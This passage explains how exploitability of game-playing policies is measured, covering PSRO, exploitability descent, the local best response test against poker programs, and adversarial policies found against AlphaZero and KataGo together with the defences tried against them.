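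An exact value is a ceiling as well as a floor. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player whose policy has a low exact exploitability can lose little on average to any opponent, including opponents nobody has thought of. (With three or more players, the value covers only one player deviating at a time.)

Exact computation has since reached more games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability computations for five large games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact values for games over 10,000 times the size of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game often used as a benchmark. Exact computation requires enough memory to hold every situation a player can distinguish, and a program must be able to traverse the whole game tree. For larger games,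 the 2026 paper describes head-to-head play as the standard measure, which compares a policy only with the opponents it plays.

### Adding a trained response in each round

Many learning systems also use approximate best responses during training. One example is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. Like Parallel Nash Memory, PSRO stores policies and in each round trains a new response to the other players' current mixtures of stored policies. It chooses these mixtures using estimated payoffs between the stored policies, for example by finding an equilibrium of the small game in which each player can choose only among its stored policies.

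In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO might start with only rock. The trainer returns paper, which beats rock, so both players now play only paper. The trainer then returns scissors. All three actions are now stored, so the small game has the same equilibrium as the full game.

This works in general if the trainer always returns an exact deterministic best response, the payoff estimates are exact, and each player has finitely many deterministic policies. If no response improves on the current mixtures, those mixtures are a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise at least one response must be new, since the mixtures already do at least as well as every stored policy. Because there are finitely many policies to add, the process must eventually end, though the list may become enormous first.

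The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about the trainer. If the trainer never finds scissors, PSRO stops with both players always playing paper, though each could gain 1 by switching to scissors. Reinforcement learning with neural networks does not in general guarantee even an ε-best response, partly because gradient search can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Without that guarantee, PSRO's convergence means only that this trainer stopped finding improvements.

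PSRO is a double oracle method. Over 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that deep learning algorithms based on double oracle, fictitious play or counterfactual regret minimisation did not outperform generic policy gradient methods. They measured exploitability exactly, so a weak approximate best response cannot explain this result. However, they tested only five games, and the methods could rank differently in games too large for exact measurement.

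### Descending an estimate of exploitability

Martin and Sandholm train policies to reduce exploitability directly. Computing best responses at every step would be too slow in most games, so they train the responses alongside the policies. They update the responses to increase the estimated gain from switching to them, and update the policies to reduce that gain.

They try two ways of approximating the best response. The first trains a neural network that takes all the players' current policies as input and outputs a candidate best response for each player. This helps in the game where one player lowers xy and the other raises it. Ordinary learners circle the equilibrium in that game partly because a player has to relearn its reply whenever the other's number changes sign. The network can store both replies because it takes the other's number as input. The second method keeps ten candidate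 responses per player and trains the policies against whichever does best. The weaker candidates keep learning too, with less weight, because otherwise one candidate might win every time and the other nine would never change.

Martin and Sandholm ran each experiment 64 times and compared their methods with other gradient-based ones, including extragradient and optimistic steps. Their methods converged fastest in the xy game, in two- and three-player Kuhn poker (a very small poker game) and in rock-paper-scissors with three or four actions. In three-player matching pennies and in Shapley's game, a classic example of a game in which learning cycles, their methods converged while the others diverged. Their methods also did best at training small GANs, but those experiments measured the distance between generated and real data, so they give no direct evidence about exploitability.

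A low exploitability estimate can be misleading because it is a lower bound. In the two-peak game, player 1 can stop at −0.974, although 1.024 would earn about 0.40 more. Gradient descent on exploitability can stop there even with exact best responses, but the exploitability of about 0.40 would reveal the problem. If a learned response were also stuck on the lower peak, the estimate would be 0. With ten responses that start at random points and take small steps, the chance that all ten get stuck is below 0.1%. In a game with thousands of parameters, a much smaller share of starting points may lead to the better policy.

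### Poker programs that were close only to each other

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em allows bets of almost any size and has over 10^160 decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response. In 2016, the leading programs solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. In that year's competition, every match between two of the top three programs was decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h), where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.

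Lisý and Bowling tested such programs with a simple opponent they call local best response, or LBR. LBR keeps a probability for each of the program's 1,326 possible private hands and updates them by Bayes' rule after each of the program's actions, using the program's own policy. It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming nobody bets again. LBR plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win.

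The table gives LBR's winnings in mBB/h against Slumbot, which came second in the competition, and against a program that distinguishes every hand but plans for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Where LBR chooses its actions only in the last two betting rounds, it always checks or calls in the earlier rounds.

| Actions LBR considers | Rounds | Slumbot | Four-action program |
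|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | 522 | −424 |
| The four actions | Last two | 4,020 | −536 |
| Fold, call and 56 bets | All four | 763 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call and 56 bets | Last two | 3,763 | 2,403 |

Slumbot would lose over five times as much to LBR as it would by folding every hand, which loses only 750 mBB/h. The margin of 24 mBB/h showed only that the top programs were about equally good against each other.

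Giving LBR more options did not always make it stronger. With 56 bets available from the start, it bet before it had learned much about the program's hand. Making it wait raised its winnings against Slumbot from 763 to 3,763.

The four-action program is the clearest warning that a result for a restricted class of deviations may not carry over to the full game. An exact best response limited to the same four actions wins only 90 mBB/h against it, so the program was fairly close to equilibrium in the four-action game. But it treated any other bet as one of the sizes it was built for, and LBR won 2,403 mBB/h by exploiting this.

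### A trained responder

LBR depends on poker knowledge, so Timbers and colleagues developed a more general responder. It combines tree search with a neural network that learns from play against the fixed policy how good each situation is. They first tested it where the exact value was known. Against random play in limit hold'em, exact best responses gain 8,800 mBB/h, summed over the two players. The learned responder gained 7,960 and LBR 5,690. Against rough equilibrium approximations in seven small games, the learned responder achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value. Such tests give some idea of how often the search would miss an improvement, at least against similar policies.

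Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the learned responder won 1,259 mBB/h. This is more than LBR won when it could bet from the start, but less than a third of what LBR won when it had to wait before betting. A single learned responder can therefore badly underestimate exploitability, even if it passed its earlier tests.

Training order mattered even more in Go. Timbers and colleagues tested two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself. When trained directly against them, the responder won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. They then trained it against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, raising the number in stages to 800, and its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, interpret the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations.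 On either reading, the responder went from losing most of its games to winning most of them, although the policy under test had not changed.

The version that was harder to exploit won only 23% of its games against the other, so choosing between them by head-to-head play would have favoured the more exploitable one.

### KataGo and its defences

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days. Their first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. They patched KataGo so that it could not pass when passing might change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

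Those 1,000 losses show with 95% confidence that this adversary's true win rate was below 0.3%, but they don't bound the win rates of other adversaries. Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and after about 2,200 GPU-days they produced an adversary that won 95.7% of games. KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move in those games, more than enough to be superhuman. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It loses to human amateurs, so it found a specific weakness without playing Go well. More search helped KataGo, but at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

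In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including positions from this attack in training. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries:

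- KataGo's own training on attack positions, as it stood in December 2023, failed against a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, after 6% as much training as KataGo. A ring attack won 56% against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a version that beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 positions with under 5% of the defender's training compute, though only 4% at 4,096. The ninth-round adversary, with 26% of the compute, still won 42% at 65,536.
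- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness. The new program lost 78% of games at 65,536 positions.

The second experiment also included failed searches that made the defence look stronger than it was. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did poorly, but the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, also won against the versions from those rounds. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in local minima.

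The defences did make attacks harder, and defending against any fixed adversary took little computing power. In the alternating rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against many more attacks might work, or that methods such as PSRO might discover and remove such weaknesses automatically, though PSRO would still need a trainer that finds the attacks.

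### What a claim of convergence should state

"Training converged to a Nash equilibrium" is a claim about all deviations, so a report should specify which deviations the test covered. For the four-action program, "an exact best response using the same four actions wins 90 mBB/h" is true and informative. Without the words "using the same four actions", the statement would understate the best response's winnings by a factor of more than 25.

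If the search was approximate, its budget and method matter as much as its result. For example, a report that a trained responder won 20% of games against AlphaZero means little without the training schedule. It also helps to show how the gain changed as the search continued, and how the same search performed against policies of known exploitability. A responder that is still improving when training stops has not reached its limit, and even levelling off doesn't show that it has, because the search may be stuck.

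A report of the gain found needs to give a unit, a margin of error and a baseline such as always folding, not just describe the gain as *approximately zero*. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) gives most of these details for Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Trained responders earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. The paper names the learning algorithm and reports 1,000 rounds of play per position at each evaluation. It presents the result as an estimate of exploitability. The decline shows that responders of this kind had more trouble with the later versions, but a stronger responder might still earn well over 0.25.

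When an exact test is possible, the report should also identify the policy and game tested. *NashDreamer* (2026) does this well. Its agent learns a model of the game, and an evaluation inside that model could miss the model's errors, so the evaluation queries the trained network in every situation of the true game and then computes each player's best response over the full game tree. The only remaining approximation is the network's numerical output. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also gives its formula, including the division by the number of players, and computes best responses exactly by linear programming.

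Dismissing the worst case because no real opponent could find it also requires evidence about how hard the search is. Timbers and colleagues accept that limited access to an agent may make such a search unrealistic, and they treat head-to-head results and exploitability as complementary. But one of KataGo's attackers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and then, playing without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the attackers' team.
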